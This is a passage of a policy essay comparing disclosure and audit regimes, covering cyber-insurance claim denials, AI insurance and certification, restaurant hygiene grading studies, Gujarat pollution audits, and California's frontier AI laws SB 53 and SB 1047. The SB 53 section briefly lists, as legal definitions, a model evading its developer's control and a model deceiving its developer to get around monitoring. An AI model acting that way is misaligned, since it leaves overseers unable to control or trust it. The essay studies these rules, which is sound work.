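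Hamilton's policy excluded any loss whose root cause was the absence of multi-factor authentication (MFA), and the insurer decided that the exclusion applied. CBC's *Insurance won't cover $5M in City of Hamilton claims for cyberattack* puts the refused claims at about C$5 million. The $18.3M in the headline of Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025) is the full cost of recovery, which is much more than the city claimed.

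The two cases differ in law as well as in their facts:

| | False application (ICS) | Unmet policy term (Hamilton) |
|---|---|---|
| What the insurer examines | Whether the answers were true when the company gave them | Whether the safeguard was in place at the time of the attack |
| Link to the attack | None required, if the answer affected the decision to insure | The missing safeguard had to be the root cause |
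| Result | No policy, for this claim or any other | No payment for this loss |

If a dishonest employee had copied files onto a memory stick, MFA would have made no difference, so Hamilton's exclusion, as the city described it, would not have applied. Travelers, however, could still have rescinded ICS's policy after such a theft.

The wording about root cause was open to dispute. Cyrus Tehrani, Hamilton's acting chief information officer, told reporters that the attackers would have got in even with MFA. If he was right, the exclusion should not have applied. But the Hamilton Independent reports that lawyers hired by the city to review the refusal agreed with the insurer. The city did not sue. The lawyers' conclusion is stronger evidence than Tehrani's remark because they had an incentive to find a flaw in the insurer's decision.

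City staff had known about the MFA requirement since the fall of 2022. They ran a pilot in a few departments in 2023 and were preparing to extend MFA to the rest when the attack happened. Councillor Brad Clark complained that staff had not told the council. CHCH's *Councillors seek answers after Hamilton denied insurance claim for 2024 cyberattack* reports that he repeatedly asked who had been responsible for complying with the policy, but was not given a name. The insurer had set the requirement and staff knew they had not met it, but the taxpayers who would bear the cost did not learn this until July 2025, seventeen months after the attack.

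### When a lie pays

An invented example shows how strongly the threat of rescission should deter a company. A false answer about MFA saves it $30,000 in premium. Each year it has a 5 percent chance of a $2 million loss, and after a loss there is a 60 percent chance that the insurer discovers the lie and rescinds. The company's expected lost cover is

0.05 × 0.60 × $2,000,000 = $60,000.

Lying saves the company $30,000 but costs it $60,000 on average, so a company that compares the two amounts would tell the truth. The saving equals the average cost when the chance of rescission is 30 percent. A cautious company would be even less willing to lie, since people buy insurance because they fear a large loss more than its average cost suggests they should.

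This result depends on the company bearing the whole loss. Suppose instead that 80 percent of the harm falls on customers whose data the attackers steal, and that those customers never recover anything from the company. Only $400,000 of the loss is then its own. Or suppose that the company does owe the full $2 million but has just $500,000 in assets, so that it would go bankrupt before paying the rest:

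| Situation | Most the company itself can lose | Expected lost cover | Average result of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bears and can pay the whole loss | $2,000,000 | $60,000 | Loses $30,000 |
| Outsiders bear 80 percent | $400,000 | $12,000 | Gains $18,000 |
| It has only $500,000 | $500,000 | $15,000 | Gains $15,000 |

In the bankruptcy case, rescission also hurts the people the company harmed. They have to share $500,000, when they might have collected up to $2 million from the insurer had the policy stayed in force.

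The example also assumes that an honest company could still buy the policy at a higher price, but Travelers said it would have refused to insure ICS. If such an applicant lies and is caught, it ends up uninsured, as it would have been if it had told the truth, though it may also face legal costs or fraud charges. If it isn't caught, it gets cover it could not otherwise have bought. Rescission alone is therefore a weak deterrent for such an applicant, and triple damages like those contractors face would deter it more.

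### Evidence that insurers improve security

Economists and policymakers hoped that insurers would improve network security as they had improved fire safety, by rewarding precautions with lower premiums. Woods and Moore examined whether this had happened, using several earlier studies and interviews with nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market. They concluded that cyber insurance was "a weak form of governance at present".

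A study by Romanosky and colleagues found that 45 percent of the pricing formulas insurers had filed with US regulators did not include information security. Large clients often skipped the application form and answered questions in a meeting or phone call, and some questions went unanswered.

Woods and Moore blamed competition, because brokers steered applicants toward the insurers that asked the least, and an insurer that asked hard questions lost business. Brokers also earned a percentage of the premium, so they had a reason to negotiate for broad cover instead of a cheap policy with strict security terms. The discounts insurers offered were much smaller than the cost of most security measures. Insurers helped more after an attack, when they supplied lawyers and technical experts who reduced the damage.

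Woods and Moore's finding that policies rarely made cover depend on basic security is now dated. Hamilton's insurer was seeking MFA by late 2022 and enforced the term. In *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, Woods later argued that ransomware had "shattered this equilibrium" by making room for insurers who could price risk accurately and push customers toward better security.

Whether this has reduced attacks depends partly on whether insurers ask about the right things. The case for MFA looks strong. Meyer, Burt and Romero's study of Microsoft business accounts, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), found that MFA cut the risk of compromise by 99.22 percent, and by 98.56 percent for accounts whose passwords had leaked. All three worked at Microsoft, which sells MFA.

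Insurance claims show a much smaller effect from MFA. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 report by the broker Marsh McLennan, compared clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. Clients that hardened their systems, for instance by switching off services they didn't need, were more than five times less likely to have an incident. Clients that used MFA everywhere that mattered were only 1.4 times less likely to have one.

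These findings are compatible, because Microsoft counted accounts and Marsh McLennan counted companies. A company may protect 500 accounts but leave one old server open, and an attacker needs only that server. By 2023 most insured companies also had some MFA, so a "yes" on the application no longer distinguished a careful company from a careless one.

The claims data don't prove that hardening prevents attacks, since companies that harden their systems probably take other precautions too. The data also rely on clients' own answers, and false answers would make a useful control look weaker than it is. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) avoids this problem by reconstructing 45 real incidents and assessing which measures would have blocked the attackers' path. Logging and monitoring would have helped in 26 of them. But a reconstruction depends on the researchers'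 judgment about what would have happened.

An executive quoted by the Travelers Institute says the "overwhelming majority" of cyber claims were preventable and ranks MFA first among the precautions. Travelers has seen many claims, but it gives no figures there to compare with Marsh McLennan's.

### Inspection before a loss

Defenders of insurance can reply that rescission is a last resort. An insurer can inspect an applicant before promising anything, and can immediately withhold cover or raise the price. A regulator that relies on self-certification cannot do this, and a hospital choosing a payroll company may lack the expertise to. Insurers also lose their own money if they misjudge an applicant.

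The insurer At-Bay tells customers that it scans every business it quotes. Such a scan looks at the company's network from the internet, as an attacker would, and can find an exposed login page or outdated software. These findings can predict claims. Coalition, another insurer that scans its customers, reported that customers with a certain Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023.

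A scan from outside usually can't show whether an administrator inside the network needs a second login step, so it might well have missed the problem at ICS. Bortnick and Meer also recommend penetration tests, and advise applicants to have evidence ready whenever an insurer asks. A full test could cost more than the insurer earns on a small policy. A screenshot of the login settings or a review of the applicant's existing SOC 2 report would cost almost nothing.

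Insurers may also have a reason not to check applicants' answers. An insurer that knows an answer is false and sells the policy anyway will struggle to argue later that it relied on the answer. If it never checks, it collects the premium and can investigate when the policyholder makes a claim. Woods and Moore thought insurers deserved praise for refusing careless applicants, but saw "a fine line" between that and withdrawing cover to avoid paying. They wanted a regulator, broker or consumer group to watch for the latter.

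### AI exclusions and silent cover

Insurers are now deciding what to ask companies that build or use AI. Most policies were written before the question came up and neither explicitly include nor exclude AI losses, which insurers call silent cover. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, writes that a think tank found no clear market standard in a September report and warned that silent wording could lead to disputed claims.

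American insurers have mostly responded with exclusions. Verisk, whose standard forms many of them use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions have been spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients haven't checked theirs. Some British insurers are instead adding wording that explicitly covers AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

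AI exclusions will cause their own disputes. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, notes that companies now use AI for many tasks, including screening job applicants. Suppose a rejected applicant sues for discrimination. The insurer says the claim arose out of AI, but the employer says a manager made the decision after reading the software's ranking. A broadly worded exclusion could remove cover for ordinary business that happens to involve a chatbot.

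An exclusion also affects accountability, because an insurer that won't pay for AI losses has little reason to ask how a company controls its AI.

### Specialist AI policies and AIUC-1

Other insurers have begun to sell the missing cover. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with Lloyd's insurers that can pay legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than it did initially. A chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent might qualify. The insurer therefore needs a measurement of the tool's performance before it sells the policy, which is better evidence than a ticked box on an application form. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that has raised $10 million and plans to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block their dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk.

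The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the AICPA's partner in its new AI certification, connects insurance to AIUC-1, a published standard for AI agents that covers subjects such as security, privacy and reliability. An outside auditor checks whether a company meets the standard, the company's AI system undergoes repeated technical tests, and AIUC offers insurance to companies that pass.

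AIUC's certification could improve on the cyber application, since someone other than the applicant examines the system before a loss. It shares a weakness with SOC 2, which is that the company seeking the certificate pays for it. AIUC's incentives depend on who pays the claims. If AIUC pays a large share, it will want a demanding standard. If it mainly earns fees and other insurers pay the claims, it could profit from certifying too many companies.

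AIUC led *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent study of this market. The study's contributors include people from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, though not all of them endorse every claim. The study cites one survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. A company can have adequate controls without mature ones, so the gap is less striking than it looks. AIUC also has a commercial interest in showing that underwriters are complacent.

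Trout and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that insurers should set premiums using test results rather than past claims. Insurers normally rely on years of claims, but the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, so old claims are a poor guide to current systems. Existing security questionnaires may not help much. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's finding that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92 percent of AI incidents. Kenneally's company aims to supply underwriters with better evidence, and her figure depends heavily on what counts as an AI incident.

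### Catastrophic AI risk

None of these policies appears to cover catastrophic risk, which under California's frontier AI law includes a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the real amount was much lower.

AI losses are hard to insure partly because they could be large, and partly because many customers could have them at the same time. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million AI loss in a year, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance that it pays more than $20 million in a year is well under 1 percent. But if every customer uses the same AI model and one defect causes all the losses together, the insurer pays nothing in most years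 and $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average is still $10 million a year, but a $1 billion payout could bankrupt the insurer.

Real markets are closer to the second case than insurers would like, because three companies supply the models for over 80 percent of deployments. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude risks of this kind that they can't yet insure, including losses from failures at the model suppliers. Even a specialist AI policy could exclude losses from a defect in the model a business's agent runs on.

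For biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI systems, they propose new institutions, which may include government backstops, catastrophe bonds and a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a financial reason to inspect its competitors' safety claims and could demand evidence they would never publish.

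## Restaurant grades and factory audits: changing the audience or the paymaster

Defense contractors and insurance applicants make statements to different recipients, but they also face different checks and penalties, so comparing them can't show how much the recipient matters. Two studies come closer to isolating a single change. In Los Angeles County, diners began to see the results of inspections the county already carried out. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the same regulator kept receiving audits of factories' pollution, but some factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, and independent engineers repeated some of the measurements.

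Both studies concern outside inspection rather than self-certification. County inspectors graded the restaurants, and third-party auditors measured the pollution. Together, the studies help separate the effect of who receives a report from the effect of who pays its writer.

### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens three evenings in a row. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants post hygiene grades, and the rule took effect on January 16, 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant that scored below 70 got a card showing its numerical score.

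The county had inspected restaurants for years, and the same department still sent the inspectors and closed the worst kitchens. The main change was that passers-by could see the result. In the county's 88 incorporated cities, restaurants received a grade card but didn't have to display it until their city adopted the posting rule.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied the change using inspection records and confidential sales tax data for 13,544 restaurants, along with hospital admissions throughout California. The average inspection score rose from about 75 to about 90 between 1996 and the end of 1998. About eight points of that came from a new scoring method in July 1997, when inspectors stopped giving a subjective overall rating. Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory posting added 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent, and that voluntary posting added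 3.25. These estimates rest mainly on comparing scores before and after the change, because every restaurant got a card at its next inspection and no ungraded group remained.

The evidence on revenue is stronger. Inspectors arrived at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card could serve as a comparison group. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Where restaurants had to post their cards, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at A-grade restaurants and by about 0.7 percent at B-grade ones, and fell by about 1 percent at C-grade ones. For an A-grade restaurant with average sales, the gain was nearly $15,000 a year.

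Where posting was voluntary, A-grade restaurants gained 3.3 percent, and restaurants with lower grades did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had led diners to think posting was compulsory everywhere. Diners might then have assumed that a restaurant hiding a B was still waiting for its inspection.

The health result attracted the most attention. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles in 1998 and rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California. Jin and Leslie compared the Los Angeles figures with those for the rest of the state and with admissions for digestive disorders that don't come from food. They concluded that compulsory grades had cut food-borne admissions by about 20 percent.

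### The salmonella outbreak

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, became suspicious of the 20 percent figure while designing a grading trial for Seattle and the surrounding King County. They found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness were so few and so erratic that even an effect of that size would be hard to detect. Jin and Leslie's data contain only 309 to 431 such admissions a year in Los Angeles, so a 20 percent change is roughly 60 to 90 people, and a single outbreak could cause that.

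Southern California had just had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. It peaked around 1994, the year before Jin and Leslie's hospital data begin. The main cause appeared to be contamination at one large egg ranch, and egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures. Ho and colleagues collected decades of illness reports and found that salmonella had then declined in neighboring counties as well. Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, followed almost the same path as Los Angeles:

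| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other Southern California counties, as if they had introduced grades in 1998. The method produced an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

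They also found a fault in the statistical model. With two comparison groups, the effect of grading should be

(change in food-borne admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere).

The original model instead assumed that, outside Los Angeles, both kinds of admission followed the same trend. In fact food-borne admissions fell while the others rose. Allowing separate trends, and using the rest of Southern California for comparison, gives

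(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01.

These are changes in logarithms, so −0.19 is a fall of about 17 percent, and the final figure means practically no effect.

The corrected model still showed a fall of about 18 percent under compulsory posting, relative to all the rest of California. When Ho and colleagues added campylobacter, the other leading food-borne infection, the estimate shrank to about 10 percent and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

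Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title. They maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the fall was insignificant when measured against the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the benefits of grading might have spilled over into neighboring counties.

A spillover from Los Angeles is possible, but the outbreak is a better explanation. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) shows that the decline began in 1994, four years before the grades. San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York City, so few people would have crossed the region for dinner. A spillover should also have appeared in Los Angeles before it appeared elsewhere, but the original method gives equally large effects across Southern California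 within the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors had reached most Los Angeles restaurants.

Handan-Nader and Ho also report that the randomized trial in King County found no evidence that grading improved health. The trial had an 85 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in illness, so a benefit that large is unlikely there, but it could have missed a smaller one. The same caution applies to Los Angeles. In an earlier version of their reanalysis, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledged that the improved methods lacked the statistical power to detect even substantial effects.

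Officials or commentators cited the health claim in 61 percent of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified over adopting restaurant grades. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, which encourages local policymakers to consider grading, links the Los Angeles program to a 13.1 percent fall in hospitalizations.

### Cleaner kitchens or kinder inspectors

Ho and colleagues did not reexamine the findings on scores and revenue. The revenue finding is more secure because it comes from tax records, which the inspectors had no part in writing. Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more generous inspectors.

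Jin and Leslie themselves saw signs that inspectors were grading generously. Before the grade cards, the scores formed a smooth curve. Afterward, they spiked sharply at 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Some restaurants may have cleaned just enough to reach 90, but Jin and Leslie thought it more plausible that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short.

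The hospital data were their main evidence that kitchens had also become cleaner, so the reanalysis weakens that conclusion too. It doesn't affect their other evidence, which is that inspectors deducted 19 percent fewer points for faults in the building, such as poor ventilation or damaged walls. An inspector can't easily ignore such a fault, because the next inspector will probably see it. This suggests some real improvement, but the evidence still comes from inspectors who may have been lenient.

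*Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012) found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. The grade inflation resembles Farrell and Gibbons's example of the recommendation letter. When only the health department used the score, a harsh inspection drove away few customers. Once diners could see the grade, an inspector who gave a restaurant an 89, just short of an A, also drove customers away. Publishing a report can therefore make it less informative for its original recipient, even if the public learns something from it.

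Later work supports the idea that diners respond to grades. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to other restaurants. A prominent alert about poor hygiene reduced them by a further 9 percent. Restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one, though this could again reflect either better hygiene or more lenient inspection.

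Voluntary disclosure works less predictably. Maricopa County, Arizona, lets restaurants choose whether to receive a public grade. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58 percent of inspections led to an online grade. Restaurants with poor results disclosed less often, but the best A-grade restaurants also disclosed less often than weaker A-grade restaurants, so a customer who assumed that a missing grade meant poor hygiene would have misjudged some of the cleanest kitchens.

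The Los Angeles evidence shows that a public grade from an official inspector can give a business a financial reason to want a good result, but not that the business would report its own result honestly. A restaurant that graded itself could try to gain the extra 5.7 percent in revenue by cleaning its kitchen or by giving itself an A it hadn't earned. Diners might well distrust self-assigned grades, and then even an honest restaurant would gain little from posting one.

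### Gujarat's pollution auditors

In Gujarat, the official audience for the reports stayed the same. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. An auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. Under the usual system, the factory chooses and pays the auditor, as a software vendor does for a SOC 2 report.

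That system worked badly. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory tests at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements. The board's staff reviewed the reports mostly as a formality because the board thought them too inaccurate to use for enforcement.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test an alternative at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The board received the reports in both groups. In the treatment group, four things changed:

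- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

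Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors that they might. The control plants' auditors had reported only 7 percent of readings for fine particles in chimney gas above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. The auditors had also put 73 percent of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. The engineers found only 19 percent in that range.

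Across all pollutants, the control plants' auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more violations at the treatment plants, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and other samples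 from them were also very dirty.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions in pollution. The board's penalties probably explain this. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. So the recipient still mattered, although it was the same in both groups, since accurate reports to a body that never punished anyone might have had no effect on pollution.

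### Which change mattered most

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much of the effect came from the new paymaster, because every treatment plant got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and repeat measurements together. Testing all sixteen combinations of these three changes and the accuracy bonus would have left only about 30 plants in each group. Some combinations would also make no sense, such as paying a bonus for accuracy without measuring it.

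Duflo and colleagues expected the parts of the reform to depend on one another. If the fee rises but nobody checks the work, an auditor can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If engineers check the work but factories choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency still gets business. Assigning auditors at random doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the laboratory tests.

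There is weaker evidence about the individual parts. The pollution levels that auditors reported at treatment plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, with no similar jump at control plants. This suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, so another change at the start of the second year could have contributed. They also found tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at control plants when one of their clients' plants had recently been measured again.

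The experiment therefore only partly supports rules that deal with payment alone, and the same caution applies to the Illinois rules on paying auditors of frontier AI developers. It also lasted just two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and that the benefit from lower pollution was $7,300 per plant, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

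Random assignment and central payment can't be applied directly to self-certification, because a company that tests its own product chooses and pays the testers. A regulator can still repeat some of the tests, as NHTSA does with cars it buys from dealers. Whether that keeps a company honest depends on the penalty as well as the number of checks, as with defense contractors' scores.

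## Frontier AI laws: which safety documents go to the public and which to the state

In each case so far, someone other than the company wrote the criteria. For example, a federal agency sets the 300 g limit for bicycle helmets, and a manufacturer can't choose a higher one. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, mostly write their own criteria in a document called a frontier AI framework, which describes how the developer will assess and limit catastrophic risks from those models. A framework might name a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, then explain how the company tests for it and what safeguards it will add if a model has it.

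Safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within about eight months. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar documents. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require them.

### A standard that the developer writes

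The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires every "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework. The term covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's danger thresholds, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased models from theft. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and no minimum standard for safeguards.

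The state can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, which makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. Suppose one developer promises to test each new model with 50 novices, and to hold the model back if they get twice as far toward making a weapon as people using a search engine. A second developer promises to consider biological risks and take appropriate measures. An investigator could count the novices and find that the first developer had broken its promise, while the second could do very little and still argue that it had complied.

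Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that a company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. The group adds that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. SB 53 makes this slightly harder by requiring the developer to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Readers can then compare the two versions, but the change may already have been in force for a month.

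Anthropic supported SB 53 and reasonably argued in a letter to legislators that, without a legal duty, developers might weaken their safety and disclosure programs to compete. The law stops a developer from saving time by quietly ignoring a promise, but the developer can still openly make a weaker one.

### What the public receives in California

The developer posts the framework on its website. It must also publish a transparency report there by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A frontier developer with less revenue needs to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses.

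Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or use of it, will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
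- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm from information that people could readily find elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a model that stole $1 billion through thousands of unconnected small thefts would probably fall outside the definition.

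SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But the law doesn't give any state official an express right to read that text, so the attorney general would probably need a subpoena or a lawsuit to get it.

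### What goes to the Office of Emergency Services

California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response, receives two kinds of documents that the public doesn't.

One is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models. The developer sends it every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it to write software for its own researchers, and releases it in July. The office should learn something in the spring about the risks of that internal use, but the public would get no report on the model until July. If the company never released the model, the public might never get one.

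The other is a report of a critical safety incident, due within 15 days of discovery. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior, and death or bodily injury results.
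- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the first category would therefore not require a report, even though a warning would be most useful then.

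Incident reports and internal-use summaries are both exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office will send the governor and legislature a yearly report on incidents, with the details combined and the names removed. It doesn't have to produce a similar report on the internal-use summaries.

The office can't punish a developer, because only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. SB 53 doesn't name the attorney general as a recipient of the internal-use summaries. It lets the office and the attorney general pass incident reports and employees' reports to other officials, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The attorney general might still obtain them by asking or by opening an investigation. Otherwise, a misleading summary might go unpenalized because the attorney general never sees it.

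### Concerns raised by employees

Employees may be the attorney general's best source of information. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about something they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

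Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company, update them every month on the investigation, and generally tell directors and officers about the reports each quarter. An employee who sues successfully over retaliation can recover attorney's fees.

The law does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public. It also excludes contractors, so it would not protect an outside tester who found a dangerous flaw. Unlike the False Claims Act, it does not offer employees a share of any penalty, so a safety researcher with valuable stock options could still lose a lot of money by speaking up.

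### False statements and the penalty cap

SB 53 bans frontier developers from saying anything materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks.

The ban exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed its safeguards worked, but had no reasonable basis for saying so, could still break the law. This standard is closer to the rule for carmakers' certificates than to the False Claims Act.

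As written, the ban covers statements to anyone, whether or not the law requires them, so it applies to a podcast interview or a letter to an insurer as well as a framework. In the comments on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online explainer, one reader worried that companies would respond by talking less about catastrophic risk. Another commenter, tlevin, replied that companies still have to publish their frameworks and risk assessments. But a cautious executive could still decline to discuss the subject in an interview.

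The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a false claim that appears in five documents might be one violation or five. Only large developers face the penalty, even though part of the ban also applies to smaller frontier developers.

A false statement may have more serious consequences for a company than the fine under SB 53. The law leaves other legal remedies in place, so investors could still sue for securities fraud and the Federal Trade Commission could act against a deceptive public claim. Publication also lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, as critics of OpenAI did in 2026.

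### The compliance statement in SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, *California Senate Bill SB1047*. It would have required each developer of a covered model to send the attorney general a statement of compliance every year, and another within 30 days of first releasing a model. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign each statement.

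The signer would have had to describe the harms the model might cause and the risk that the company's safety plan would fail to prevent them even if followed. They would also have had to explain how they had checked compliance, including which materials they had read and what testing supported the statement. An officer who had checked nothing would have had to admit it or lie to the attorney general. An earlier draft went further and required a yearly certification, under penalty of perjury, to a new state body called the Frontier Model Division, according to the California Legislature's comparison of versions.

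SB 1047 would have required developers to publish redacted versions of their safety plans and audit reports, and to let the attorney general read the full versions on request. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a later violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and that it might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models proved as dangerous. In his published reasons, he did not object to sending the attorney general a signed statement. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report influenced SB 53.

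### What changed while legislators drafted SB 53

SB 53 started out stronger than the version Newsom signed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, says that legislators narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. Several of the changes affected who would learn what:

| | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
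|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments for internal use | Subject to public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| False statements | No exception for good faith | Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
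| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |

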